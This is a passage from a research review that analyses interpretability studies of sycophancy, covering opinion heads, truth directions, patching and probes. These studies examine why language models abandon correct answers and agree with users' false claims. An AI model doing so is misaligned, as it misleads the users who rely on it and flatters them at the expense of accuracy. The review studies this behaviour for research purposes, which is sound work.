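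The correct answer did not gain a strong lead at any layer of the pressured run. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from emerging. This conclusion fits the paper's title only in the looser sense that the opinion overrides knowledge stored in the weights, since a preference that never emerged can't be overridden. The curves summarise many questions, so they could hide a minority in which the correct answer briefly led. Because the lens detects only an answer signal, it could also have missed a truth signal.

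Wang and colleagues tested whether the late layers cause the agreement by patching activity between the neutral and pressured runs. Copying activity from the neutral run into the pressured run reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying it the other way raised agreement to 47%. However, they patched at layer 32, the last layer, where they had measured the largest difference between the runs. Patching that late mostly copies an answer the model has already formed, so it reveals little about how the user's opinion took effect.

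### Telling an opinion apart from an answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer and added a third run, which let them separate the opinion's arrival from the model's choice of an answer. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, starting from 2,476 MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly without the opinion and still found the correct answer when they swapped the options' labels or texts. The model also had to change its answer to match at least one of the three wrong opinions, which Llama did on 32.8% of the questions it knew. Every remaining case was therefore a sycophantic answer, which is not true of all the cases counted in agreement rates across MMLU.

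In one question the correct answer is (D), helium. The three runs go as follows:

- Neutral run: the prompt contains the question and the options, and the model answers D.
- Pressured run: the user also says that they believe the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model answers B.
- Label-swapped run: there is no opinion, but helium and hydrogen have exchanged labels. The model answers B, which is now correct.

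Every prompt ends with the start of the model's own reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer. At this last position, Chen and colleagues copied the residual stream from the neutral run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. After each patch, they measured Δ, the score for the neutral run's answer (D) minus the score for the patched run's original answer (B). Their normalised logit difference is the share of the gap in Δ between the two runs that the patch closes. Suppose Δ is 4 in the neutral run and −2 in the pressured run, and a patch at layer 14 brings it to 1. The normalised logit difference is then (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, meaning the patch closed half of the gap.

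A patch into the label-swapped run can restore D only if the last position in the neutral run already contains something that stands for D. In Llama, these patches did almost nothing up to layer 16 and had a large effect from layer 17 onward, so the last position seems to hold no answer before layer 17. The logit lens result is consistent with this, since the correct option had a probability of 0.23 at layer 16 of the neutral run, which is about chance.

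Patches from the neutral run into the pressured run start to restore the correct answer, helium, at around layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, the neutral run has no answer to transplant yet, so the patch must work by removing some trace of the user's opinion. The model's later layers then compute helium themselves. These patches are much more informative than a patch at the last layer, and they show that the opinion reaches the last position before any answer does.

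### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched attention heads one at a time. From layer 17 onwards, heads with large effects in the pressured run also tended to have large effects in the label-swapped run (r = 0.85). These late heads appear to retrieve the answer, whatever it is. Before layer 17, another group of heads had an effect only in the pressured run, where the user states an opinion. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. In Llama, replacing the outputs of just four of them with their outputs from the neutral run reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

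They then trained probes to read an answer from each head's output. In the pressured run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. In the neutral run, they strongly encoded neither. The late heads encoded whichever answer the model was about to give, which was helium in the neutral run and hydrogen in the pressured run.

The phrase "not strongly" allows for a weak signal. Before training each probe, Chen and colleagues reduced the head's output to its ten main directions of variation, which could have discarded a small trace of the truth. But a probe that detects only the user's answer can rule out that option and guess correctly a third of the time instead of a quarter, so a score slightly above chance would not show that a head represents the truth.

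The results of ablating the opinion heads are consistent with these heads carrying the user's opinion and little else that the model needs. The table gives the last layer before retrieval and the largest changes, in percentage points, from ablating a single head.

| Model | Last layer before retrieval | Largest gain in accuracy, pressured run | Largest loss in accuracy, neutral run |
|---|---|---|---|
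| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 17.8 | 5.3 |

The opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma. Patching the ten strongest heads reduced agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

These heads seem to do more than copy a letter from the user's remark. Chen and colleagues had the user describe the wrong answer without using any of its words, so that hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight out of ten for trivia questions without lettered options, and for conversations in which the user named a wrong answer only after the model had given the right one.

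Chen and colleagues infer that opinion heads carry a reference, something like "the answer the user favours", rather than the wrong answer itself. Later layers then have to work out which answer that is from the rest of the prompt. When the researchers copied a late head's output into an unrelated question, the wrong answer from the original question became much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect.

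### Whether the model retrieved the truth

When the user states an opinion, these results fit the "truth not retrieved" pattern better than the others. The opinion reaches the position where the model chooses its answer at around layer 12, and when the model retrieves an answer from layer 17, it retrieves the user's. There is no earlier correct answer at that position for the opinion to replace. Truth-guided avoidance also looks unlikely, because the opinion heads carry little information about the correct answer they would have to avoid. These heads would presumably work the same way if the user named the correct answer, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

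The possibility that the user's opinion outweighs the truth is harder to rule out, because this could happen inside the attention heads. A head gives each position a score and divides its attention in proportion to e raised to that score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head in the neutral run scores the helium option at 3 and hydrogen at 1. Helium then gets e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%, of the attention they share. If the opinion adds 4 to hydrogen's score, helium's share falls to 12%, although its score is still 3. The model would still contain a signal favouring helium, but little information about it would reach the last position.

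Some evidence suggests that the model keeps what it needs to find the correct answer. Neither ablating an opinion head nor patching between layers 12 and 16 gives the model an answer, yet it often chooses correctly after either intervention. This doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer before the intervention. It may have been able to do so but not yet done it.

The choice of contrast also limits which heads the search can find. Comparing prompts with and without an opinion is a good way to find heads that carry opinions, but comparing correct with incorrect opinions is better suited to finding heads that register falsehood. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used a contrast of that second kind.

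The timing of the measurements may help reconcile these findings with those of Ying and colleagues, whose probes distinguished sycophantic from honest agreement almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues averaged activity over the words of the answer, while Chen and colleagues measured it at the position just before the answer. A model could fail to retrieve the truth when it chooses an answer, but still represent that answer as doubtful after writing it.

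### What remains at the answer options

Information about the correct answer might remain at the positions of the answer options, even if it never reaches the last position. The most relevant evidence comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters a factual question, then an argument for a wrong answer, and then four options. The arguments appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. The models had a standing instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement with the user, but the arguments still turned between 34% and 63% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model.

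In Llama-3-8B, a single attention head at layer 17 had most of the influence. Copying its output from the neutral run raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Sun and colleagues found that this head passes on whichever option it attends to. When they restored only the head's attention pattern, the probability still rose by 42 points, so the argument works mainly by redirecting the head's attention. Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins at layer 17 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so the two groups may have found the same step.

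The redirection begins in earlier layers. Heads there read key words in the argument and alter a feature at the positions of the options, and this feature largely determines which option later heads attend to. The answer's name doesn't have to appear in the argument. When Sun and colleagues replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, persuasion became less frequent, but the same later heads still mattered most.

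Sun and colleagues also trained probes on activity at the options while the model was giving in. On new questions, the probes distinguished the correct option from the one the argument supported with 81% to 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But the test left out the other two options, so a probe could succeed by detecting which option the user had argued for, without any information about which was true. The result therefore doesn't establish that a truth signal survives persuasion. If one does, a probe should also distinguish the correct option from the two wrong ones the user didn't argue for.

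Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They trained a small correction to how the influential heads read the prompt, then applied it to persuasive arguments about new questions. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy under persuasion rose from 49% to 90%. If the correction had only stopped the heads from choosing the option the user argued for, and the model had then guessed among the other three, accuracy would have risen by at most 17 points, about a third of the 51% of answers that were wrong. The actual gain was 41 points. Gains in Llama and Qwen (21 and 23 points) also exceeded what guessing could achieve (15 and 16), while Gemma's 12 points barely exceeded its limit of 11.

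Since the correction uses nothing from a neutral run, the pressured run must still contain some information that favours the correct option. This might be a truth signal, or only a learned association between the question and that option. Either would help the model answer correctly without showing that the model was using the truth to avoid the correct answer.

These models process text from left to right, so the activity at each position depends only on that position and the text before it. If the user gives an opinion after the options, it can't change what the model has already computed at the options. Any truth signal there will be the same as in a neutral run, even if the model never uses it afterwards. Finding such a signal would therefore not meet the truth-tracking requirement. Researchers would need to show that the model uses the signal later, when it chooses its answer, to avoid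 the correct option.

The heads that Sun and colleagues identified also respond to good evidence. In a separate test, the models read either a passage that left a question open or a longer version that settled it. Copying the output of Llama's main head from the run with the longer passage into the run with the shorter one produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases, compared with 47.4% for Gemma's main head and no more than 6% for either of Qwen's. Persuasion therefore seems to use, at least in part, the same machinery that lets a model learn from what it reads. This fits the deflationary account, in which ordinary processing goes wrong without any special mechanism for self-deception.

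### Doubt without a rival answer

Content-free pushback doesn't propose another answer, so the opinion heads have no opinion to pass on. When Chen and colleagues tested it, Llama dropped the correct answer on 38.6% of the questions it could answer correctly, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. That left only 12 usable examples for Gemma, too few to analyse its heads.

They compared these conversations with similar ones in which the user also proposed a wrong answer. The effects of Llama's early heads were only weakly correlated between the two settings (r = 0.27), and only four heads ranked among the ten strongest in both. Mistral also relied on a largely different set of heads under pushback.

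Some of Llama's pushback heads seem to work against the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from before the model's first answer, the correct answer recovered. Probes showed that several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress the original answer and so allow another answer to replace it.

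This is the best candidate for truth-guided avoidance among the patching results. The heads carry a signal for the correct answer but appear to push the model away from that answer. This is similar to the businesswoman letting the phone ring when she recognises her accountant's number.

However, the model's first answer was correct in every example, so a probe for the correct answer is also a probe for the model's earlier answer. The heads may suppress whatever the model said before, whether or not it is true. They would only need to detect "(D)" in the model's earlier reply. Both explanations predict the results that Chen and colleagues obtained, so the results are not evidence for one over the other.

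When the user proposed a wrong answer, the pushback heads had the opposite effect and favoured the correct answer over the user's. This makes it more plausible that the heads don't track which answer is true. A simple explanation is that they lower the score of whichever answer appeared last in the conversation. After content-free pushback, that is the model's own correct answer. When the user proposes hydrogen, it is hydrogen, and lowering its score helps the correct answer, helium. Researchers have found heads in other models that lower the score of words already in the text, a behaviour known as copy suppression. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the heads might instead carry information about which answer is true in both settings, while later layers use it differently.

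The claim of suppression also needs more support. Patching shows that the heads' outputs help change the answer, and the probes show what those outputs contain, but the suppressed answer may not be the part that causes the change. Chen and colleagues ablated the opinion heads but report no similar ablation of the pushback heads. Their probe results for the pushback heads come only from Llama.

### Doubting an answer that was wrong to begin with

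Researchers could separate the two readings by planting a wrong first answer to a question the model can answer, then expressing doubt about it. If the planted reply were "(B) Hydrogen", the correct answer and the previous answer would be different options, so the two readings would imply opposite results.

| | Heads steer away from the truth | Heads suppress the previous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that the heads encode | Helium | Hydrogen |
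| Answer whose score they lower | Helium | Hydrogen |
| Effect of ablating the heads | The model chooses helium more often | The model stays with hydrogen more often |

The heads might also become active only when the first answer is true. That would still suggest that the model distinguishes true answers from false ones before it abandons the true ones, which would support truth-guided avoidance. The test should use each wrong option equally often, so that tracking a particular letter can't explain the result. It would also help to include conversations in which the user asks the model to repeat its answer without expressing doubt. If the heads encoded the previous answer there too, they would be recording the conversation rather than responding to pressure.

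Existing behavioural data can't replace this experiment. When Genadi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, 11% of all answers went from wrong to right after the user expressed doubt, and 36% stayed wrong. About 23% of wrong first answers therefore became right, while 40.7% of right ones became wrong. These figures don't show how often the model abandoned its first answer, because an answer that "stayed wrong" may have changed from one wrong answer to another. Also, where the model was wrong to begin with, it may not have known the truth, and so could not have been avoiding it. Researchers could avoid this second problem by writing a wrong answer into a conversation about something the model does know, although the model might treat a planted answer differently from its own.

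### How far the patching results reach

Chen and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and say that nobody has tested whether the same mechanisms hold in larger ones. Most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about facts. The trivia questions extend the finding about opinion heads to short open-ended answers, but not to long conversations or written arguments. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether their mechanism applies to free-form text.

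For each question, Chen and colleagues used the wrong opinion that shifted the model most, and they analysed only cases in which the model gave in. A weaker opinion might leave more of the correct answer in place at the last position, and in close cases the model might retrieve the truth before the opinion outweighs it. Comparing strong and weak opinions on the same question would show whether the model usually fails to retrieve the truth, or fails mainly when the opinion has a strong effect.

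Chen and colleagues patched and probed only the last position, so "truth not retrieved" means that the correct answer did not reach the position where the model made its choice. A truth signal elsewhere might still have weakened the effect of the user's opinion or helped the model avoid the correct answer. To test this, researchers would need to ablate the signal at the answer options during a run that includes the user's opinion.

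## The case that models register the error and agree anyway

The patching experiments suggest that a model often picks the user's wrong answer without having retrieved the right one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Manav Pandey considers two explanations for why a model might agree that Sydney is Australia's capital. In "blind agreement", the model doesn't distinguish the user's false claims from true ones. In "registered-but-overridden", it detects the error, but later components produce agreement anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation, which matches "truth outweighed". The evidence comes from twelve open-weight models from five labs, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

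### Wrong labels without a user

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, reported an early version of this idea with no user to please. They showed models up to 40 labelled examples, such as sentences marked "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new sentence to label. When all the example labels were wrong, the models mislabelled the new sentence more often.

Under the logit lens, right and wrong examples had similar effects in the early layers. Their effects then diverged sharply, at around layer 13 or 14 in GPT-J, and accuracy on prompts with wrong examples fell from there on. Skipping every layer of GPT-J after the sixteenth raised its average accuracy on these prompts from 37% to 48%. Skipping late layers raised accuracy by only about 3 points in GPT2-XL and 1 point in GPT-NeoX. Much of the damage in GPT-J came from "false induction heads", late attention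 heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their wrong labels. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples.

A model might have inferred that "Positive" now means negative, in which case it would have been following the examples correctly. To check, Halawi and colleagues replaced the two words with "A" and "B". The middle layers then did no better than chance, so with the real words they must have used the words' meanings.

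The residual stream is a running total, so the early lean towards the right label probably stays in it but is outweighed by a larger push the other way from the late heads. Sycophancy does not have to work this way. Pandey cites Wang and colleagues as further evidence of a late override, but they found that the correct answer never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion.

### Heads that respond to false claims

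Pandey used trivia questions in a fixed prompt. The user says what they believe the answer is and asks, "Am I correct?" In some prompts the user is right and in others wrong. Pandey recorded the model's activity a at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the difference over N = 200 pairs:

d = (1/N) Σ (a_wrong − a_right)

Pandey calls d the sycophancy direction. Pandey also computes a second direction, for factual falsehood, by doing the same subtraction on a different set of questions, with prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. Pandey labels this one "lying", but only in a mechanistic sense that implies no knowledge or intent.

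To find the heads responsible, Pandey took each head's average output when the user was wrong, subtracted its average output when the user was right, and measured the length of the difference. A head scores highly if its output depends a lot on whether the user's claim is true. For each task, Pandey listed the top K heads, where K is the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K is 15. The lists for sycophancy and factual falsehood share 13 heads, while two lists of 15 chosen at random would share about one (15²/208).

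These two lists overlapped by 40% to 87% across the twelve models, with a median of 67%. In seven models, Pandey also ranked heads for instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and should assert a wrong answer. The table shows how much of the sycophancy list also appeared in each of the other lists.

| Model | Shared with factual falsehood | Shared with instructed lying |
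|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 74% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 40% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 36% |

All these overlaps are well above chance. The overlap with factual falsehood seems to depend on judging correctness, since it fell from 13 heads to 5 when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't involve correctness. Patching the connections between heads one at a time also had very similar effects on sycophancy and on factual judgement (correlation about 0.99 in both Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4).

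The overlap with instructed lying doesn't mean that sycophancy is a kind of lying, because a truth signal is as useful for correcting a user as for deceiving one.

Pandey also built a direction from agreement and disagreement with opinions, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, some of the same heads ranked highly again, but the opinion direction was almost at right angles to the factual one, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. By comparison, the heads' outputs for sycophancy and factual falsehood had average cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81. This suggests that the shared signal concerns facts rather than agreement in general.

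Baez and colleagues found that the directions for giving in on facts and on opinions were nearly the same in Gemma-3-12B. This may be compatible with Pandey's result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Baez and colleagues compared conversations in which the model gave in with ones in which it held firm, while Pandey compared prompts by what the user claimed. A model could have one signal for "this claim is false" that applies only to facts, and another for giving in that applies to both facts and opinions.

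### Removing the signal

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Silencing other heads with outputs of similar size had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference for agreeing. In larger models, Pandey also removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream.

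| Model | Intervention | Agreement before | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Silence shared heads | 28% | +53 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Remove direction | 10.5% | +89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Remove direction | 39% | +10.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Remove direction | 3.5% | +27 |
| Qwen3-8B | Remove direction | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Silence shared heads | 100% | −61 |

Removing a truth signal should increase agreement if the truth is outweighed, and reduce it if the model uses the truth to steer away from the correct answer. The Gemma and Llama results fit the first explanation, because removing the signal increased agreement. The clearest case is Gemma-2-27B, which agreed with every wrong user once the signal was removed. These included all the users it had agreed with before, so it can't have needed the signal in order to agree.

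Qwen3-8B is an apparent exception because silencing its shared heads made it agree less. That drop probably comes from losing the heads' average contribution and has little to do with truth, because agreement didn't change under mean ablation, which discards information about the particular claim but keeps that contribution. Agreement also didn't change when Pandey removed the direction. An agreement rate of 100% can fall but can't rise, so these two null results are some evidence that the signal wasn't causing the agreement. Pandey dismisses them on the mistaken grounds that the rate had no room to decrease. Qwen3-8B is a poor test of knowledge in any case, because it scored 50% on the true-or-false questions, which is what guessing would give.

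A more serious worry is that the direction could signal the answer the model is about to give. Pandey measured it just before the reply, when a model that is about to correct the user may already favour "no". Multiplying the direction by Gemma's final matrix showed that one end favoured words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favoured "yup" and "agreed". Removing a signal for "no" would increase agreement whether or not the model represented the truth.

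If the shared heads carried a general signal for rejecting claims, silencing them should also have affected Gemma-2-2B's answers to true-or-false questions. Its accuracy on those questions held steady, which counts somewhat against that explanation and shows that the heads carry only part of what the model knows. Even with them silenced, the model still agreed with 81% of wrong users. The opinion result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B agreed with at least 93% of the opinions they were given, so a signal for "no" would hardly have appeared in that comparison.

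Pandey also concludes that the heads responsible for recognising a falsehood make the model agree with it. If they did, silencing them in Gemma-2-2B should have reduced agreement. The claim seems to rest partly on another experiment, in which Pandey switched off every attention head in a model and then restored the shared heads, starting with the highest-ranked. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads was enough to bring agreement back to at least its usual level. In Phi-4, restoring a single head produced agreement on 41% of prompts, although the intact model agrees on only 1%.

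An effect so far above the normal rate probably doesn't show what happens in normal use. With all the other heads off, the model can barely connect the user's answer to the question, and a head that usually helps to reject false claims might push towards "yes" because it lacks its usual input. Silencing the shared heads leaves the rest of the model working, so it is better evidence of what those heads normally do, which in Gemma-2-2B is to oppose agreement.

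### What training changes

If a model registers the user's error but other influences outweigh that signal, training could reduce sycophancy by changing their relative weight without changing the signal itself. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share base weights but differ in Meta's later training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The overlap between the heads for sycophancy and factual falsehood changed much less, from 57 of the top 72 heads to 51. These counts alone don't show that the heads are the same in both models, though that seems likely given the shared base weights.

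Removing the sycophancy direction had a larger effect in the newer model, which Pandey takes to mean that training made the signal more accessible. The newer model's agreement also had more room to rise. With the direction removed, the newer model agreed with about 30% of wrong users and the older one with about 50%, so Meta's training must have reduced agreement partly through something other than this direction.

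Pandey also trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with a user who was right. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Before and after this training, Pandey tested how well a probe that distinguishes wrong users from right ones could separate plain true statements from false ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, both within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. Training on shuffled preferences barely changed the scores.

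We would expect this if the training changed how the models use the signal but left the signal intact. It is only indirect evidence about sycophantic answers, because the test statements involve no user and no pressure.

Another result is harder to explain as truth outweighed. Pandey removed the direction for factual falsehood, learned from plain statements, and reports that sycophancy fell by 14% in Mistral before the training against sycophancy, by 22% in Mistral after it, and by 42% in Gemma after it. If the models agreed less often without this signal, they may have been using it to agree, as in truth-guided avoidance. But Pandey was probably measuring a difference between scores, as in the matching test on factual judgement, because the trained Mistral already agreed with only 2% of wrong users, and a 22% cut in that rate would be less than half a percentage point. A smaller difference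 between scores could simply mean that the model was worse at telling wrong users from right ones.

### What happens when the model gives in

The paper's title is about the moment of agreement, but nearly all the paper's measurements average over every prompt where the user is wrong, including those where the model resisted. Suppose the signal had strength 1 whenever Gemma-2-2B resisted and 0 whenever it gave in. The model resists 72% of the time, so the average would be 0.72. The direction d would point the same way as if the signal were always present, and the ranking of heads would hardly change. Llama-3.3-70B gives in on 3.5% of prompts, so its average would be 0.965, and nobody could tell from that average that the signal was missing from every sycophantic answer.

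The ablation in Gemma-2-2B has a similar limit. Prompts where the model already agreed could not raise the agreement rate, so all of the increase came from prompts where it had resisted. The result shows that the heads help the model resist on those prompts.

The models may also have agreed in some cases because they didn't know the right answer. Pandey describes no check that they did. Gemma-2-2B was 69% accurate on true-or-false questions. If it had a 50% chance of being right whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 38% of the answers.

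One analysis in the appendices separates prompts by whether the model gave in. For three models, Pandey used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the correct reply, then subtracted the average for runs where the model gave in from the average for runs where it resisted.

| Model | Largest difference between the groups | Difference at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 (layer 19 of 26) | 8.9 |
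| Mistral-7B | 6.6 (layer 30 of 32) | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 (last layer) | 1.9 |

Pandey interprets the early peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that they first work out the correct answer and then override it. But each peak is a difference between the resisting and sycophantic runs, so it doesn't show what either group scored. A hypothetical peak of 20 could mean that the resisting runs score 25 and the sycophantic runs 5, so both favour the correct reply. It could also mean scores of 15 and −5, in which case the sycophantic runs already favour agreement at the peak.

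In Gemma-2-2B, the sycophantic and resisting runs are furthest apart at layer 19. If the model had registered the error equally in all runs and a late override had occurred only in some, the two groups should have looked alike in the middle layers and separated towards the end. This suggests that the sycophantic runs were missing something that the resisting runs had, but it is only modest evidence because logit lens scores are not fully comparable across layers.

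They may simply have lacked knowledge. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, point out that comparing different questions in this way may separate easy questions from hard ones. To avoid this, they used each question several times with different kinds of pushback and compared the attempts where the model gave in with those where it held firm. In models below 7 billion parameters, they found no direction that usefully separated the two. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one with an AUROC of 0.78, and removing it reduced how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one by 4.8 points, or about a quarter.

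Removing Pandey's sycophancy direction increases agreement, while removing the other sycophancy direction reduces it. These results are compatible because Pandey's direction marks a false claim by the user and the other marks giving in. So when the question is held fixed, what distinguishes sycophantic runs may not be the truth signal.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that processing it labels contradiction-sensitive is stronger in independent replies than in sycophantic ones. This again suggests that the model registers the error less when it gives in. However, the main comparison involved feedback to users, not factual questions, and the names for these kinds of processing are the researchers' interpretation.

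The best evidence for the claim in Pandey's title comes from Qwen3-8B. This model agreed with the wrong user on every held-out prompt, so almost any signal in its pressured runs was present when it gave in. Pandey trained a probe on the model to distinguish wrong users from right ones, and the probe also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Qwen3-8B probably agreed with right users too, in which case the probe can't have relied on whether the model was about to agree. The model therefore seems to retain some information related to truth while agreeing with a falsehood. That information might only reflect which answers usually go with which questions, particularly as the model's own verdicts on the statements were no better than chance.

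### Why other studies find less

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion. The user states an opinion in both halves of each comparison, so subtracting one half from the other removes whatever the model does simply because an opinion is present. Pandey's method could not have found the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues identified, which makes it a poor guide to what causes agreement. The objection does less to weaken the claim that the model registers the error, because that claim requires heads that reflect truthfulness.

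Their own method has the opposite bias, because it favours attention heads that respond to the opinion. The studies that seem to conflict often measured different things.

| Study | Runs compared | Where in the text | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | User is wrong; user is right | End of the prompt | Whether the user's claim is true |
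| Ying and colleagues | Model switches to the user's answer; model and user already agreed | Across the model's reply | Whether the model has dropped its own answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrong opinion; no opinion (only where the model gave in) | Just before the answer | How the opinion changes the answer |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Model gives in; model holds firm on the same question | End of the prompt | What leads the model to give in |

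The choice of prompts could explain much of the disagreement. If the truth signal is strong when a model resists and weak when it gives in, Pandey would find the signal in the average over all prompts. Chen and colleagues would find little of it, because they kept only the cases where the model gave in. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths would mostly miss sycophantic answers, as they did.

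The position matters because the model has a different task there in each prompt. To answer "Am I correct?", it has to judge a claim, as it does with a true-or-false question, so it isn't surprising that similar heads respond to both. Chen and colleagues instead measured activity where the model has to choose an option. A model might evaluate the user's claim when prompted to, but otherwise let the opinion guide its choice without evaluating it.

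Registering an error may also differ from knowing the correct answer. A model could represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false without having worked out that the capital is Canberra. Pandey's direction would detect the registered error, while the probes Chen and colleagues used tested for the correct answer. Both findings could then hold in the same run, if the model registered the error but didn't retrieve the correct answer. Registering the error might be enough to meet the truth-tracking requirement, since the businesswoman has to represent only that her firm won't survive, not what will happen to it instead.

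The type of probe is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores that Ying and colleagues reported. Pandey offers it as another explanation, arguing that probes trained on all of a model's activity pick up features specific to one task, while averaged differences do not. But according to the appendix of Pandey's paper, the probe with the high transfer scores was an ordinary classifier trained on the full residual stream, which is also what Ying and colleagues used.

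The evidence for a shared circuit also varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both Pandey's study and that of Chen and colleagues, is one of the weaker cases. When Pandey ranked its heads by patching them individually, the top 15 for sycophancy and the top 15 for factual falsehood had only three in common, compared with ten in Gemma-2-2B.

The question format may matter too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patched attention heads in multiple-choice runs where a misleading cue had changed a correct answer. In three models, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, whether the cue was a user's opinion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact or a mislabelled example. The same heads had only a modest role in sycophancy when the model answered freely. Multiple-choice results may therefore be weak evidence about how a model replies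 to "Am I correct?" in its own words.

Researchers could settle much of this with Pandey's data. They would keep only the questions the model answers correctly without pressure, then compare the prompts where it agreed with a user who was wrong to those where it agreed with a user who was right. The model says "yes" in both groups, so a truth direction learned from plain statements should separate them only if the model registers the error while agreeing.

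If the direction did separate them, researchers could remove it from the sycophantic runs alone and measure the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", which can change even when the reply stays the same. The result would support Davidson's version of intentionalism only if removing the direction weakened the preference for "yes". In Pandey's experiments, the effect of removing the sycophancy direction is evidence against that version, and the effect of removing the falsehood direction supports it only if the reported fall in sycophancy was a fall in agreement.

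## Whether there is a motive: base models and controls on who is speaking

Both the intentional and the motivated accounts of self-deception require a motive, so tracing how a model represents the truth internally can't by itself show that the model deceives itself. The usually proposed source of a motive is training on human preferences, which may reward agreeing with the user.

### Deference without a motive

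A model could agree with a false claim for reasons unrelated to approval. It might treat the claim as evidence. Or it might continue the text the way similar documents in its training data continue. If "I think the answer is B" usually appears in documents where the answer is B, a good predictor of text will assign B a higher probability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* defends a view of this general kind.

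If the claim is evidence, its proper effect can be calculated. Suppose a question has four options, and a speaker is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. When the speaker names B, the odds of B against any other option should be multiplied by

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

Suppose a speaker endorses B, a wrong answer to a four-option question. The model should multiply its odds on B over the correct answer by how many times likelier the speaker is to say B when B is right than when the other answer is right. If the speaker is right 70% of the time and errs evenly among the wrong options, this factor is 7. A model that favoured the correct answer over B by 4 to 1 should now favour B by 7 to 4, but one that favoured the correct answer by 100 to 1 should keep it. If the speaker is right only 10% of the time, the factor is one third, so the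 model should move away from B.

Measurements in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough comparison with this ideal. The study tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to finished assistants. For each multiple-choice question, it measured the model's lead (the log-odds of the correct answer over a particular wrong one) and the push (how much a claim reduced that lead). A model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A claim from the speaker who is right 70% of the time should produce a push of ln 7, or about 1.9, whatever the model's lead.

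When the claim came before the question, the push varied by a factor of two or three at most between loosely and firmly held answers, while the leads grew several-fold. Even base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

But the models were poor at using evidence. The unreliable stranger never made them less likely to choose the option he named. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't say that B is correct, had between half and all of the professor's effect. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the letter simply appearing in the text, which suggests the model is continuing the text rather than weighing testimony.

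### Wrong answers urged by other models

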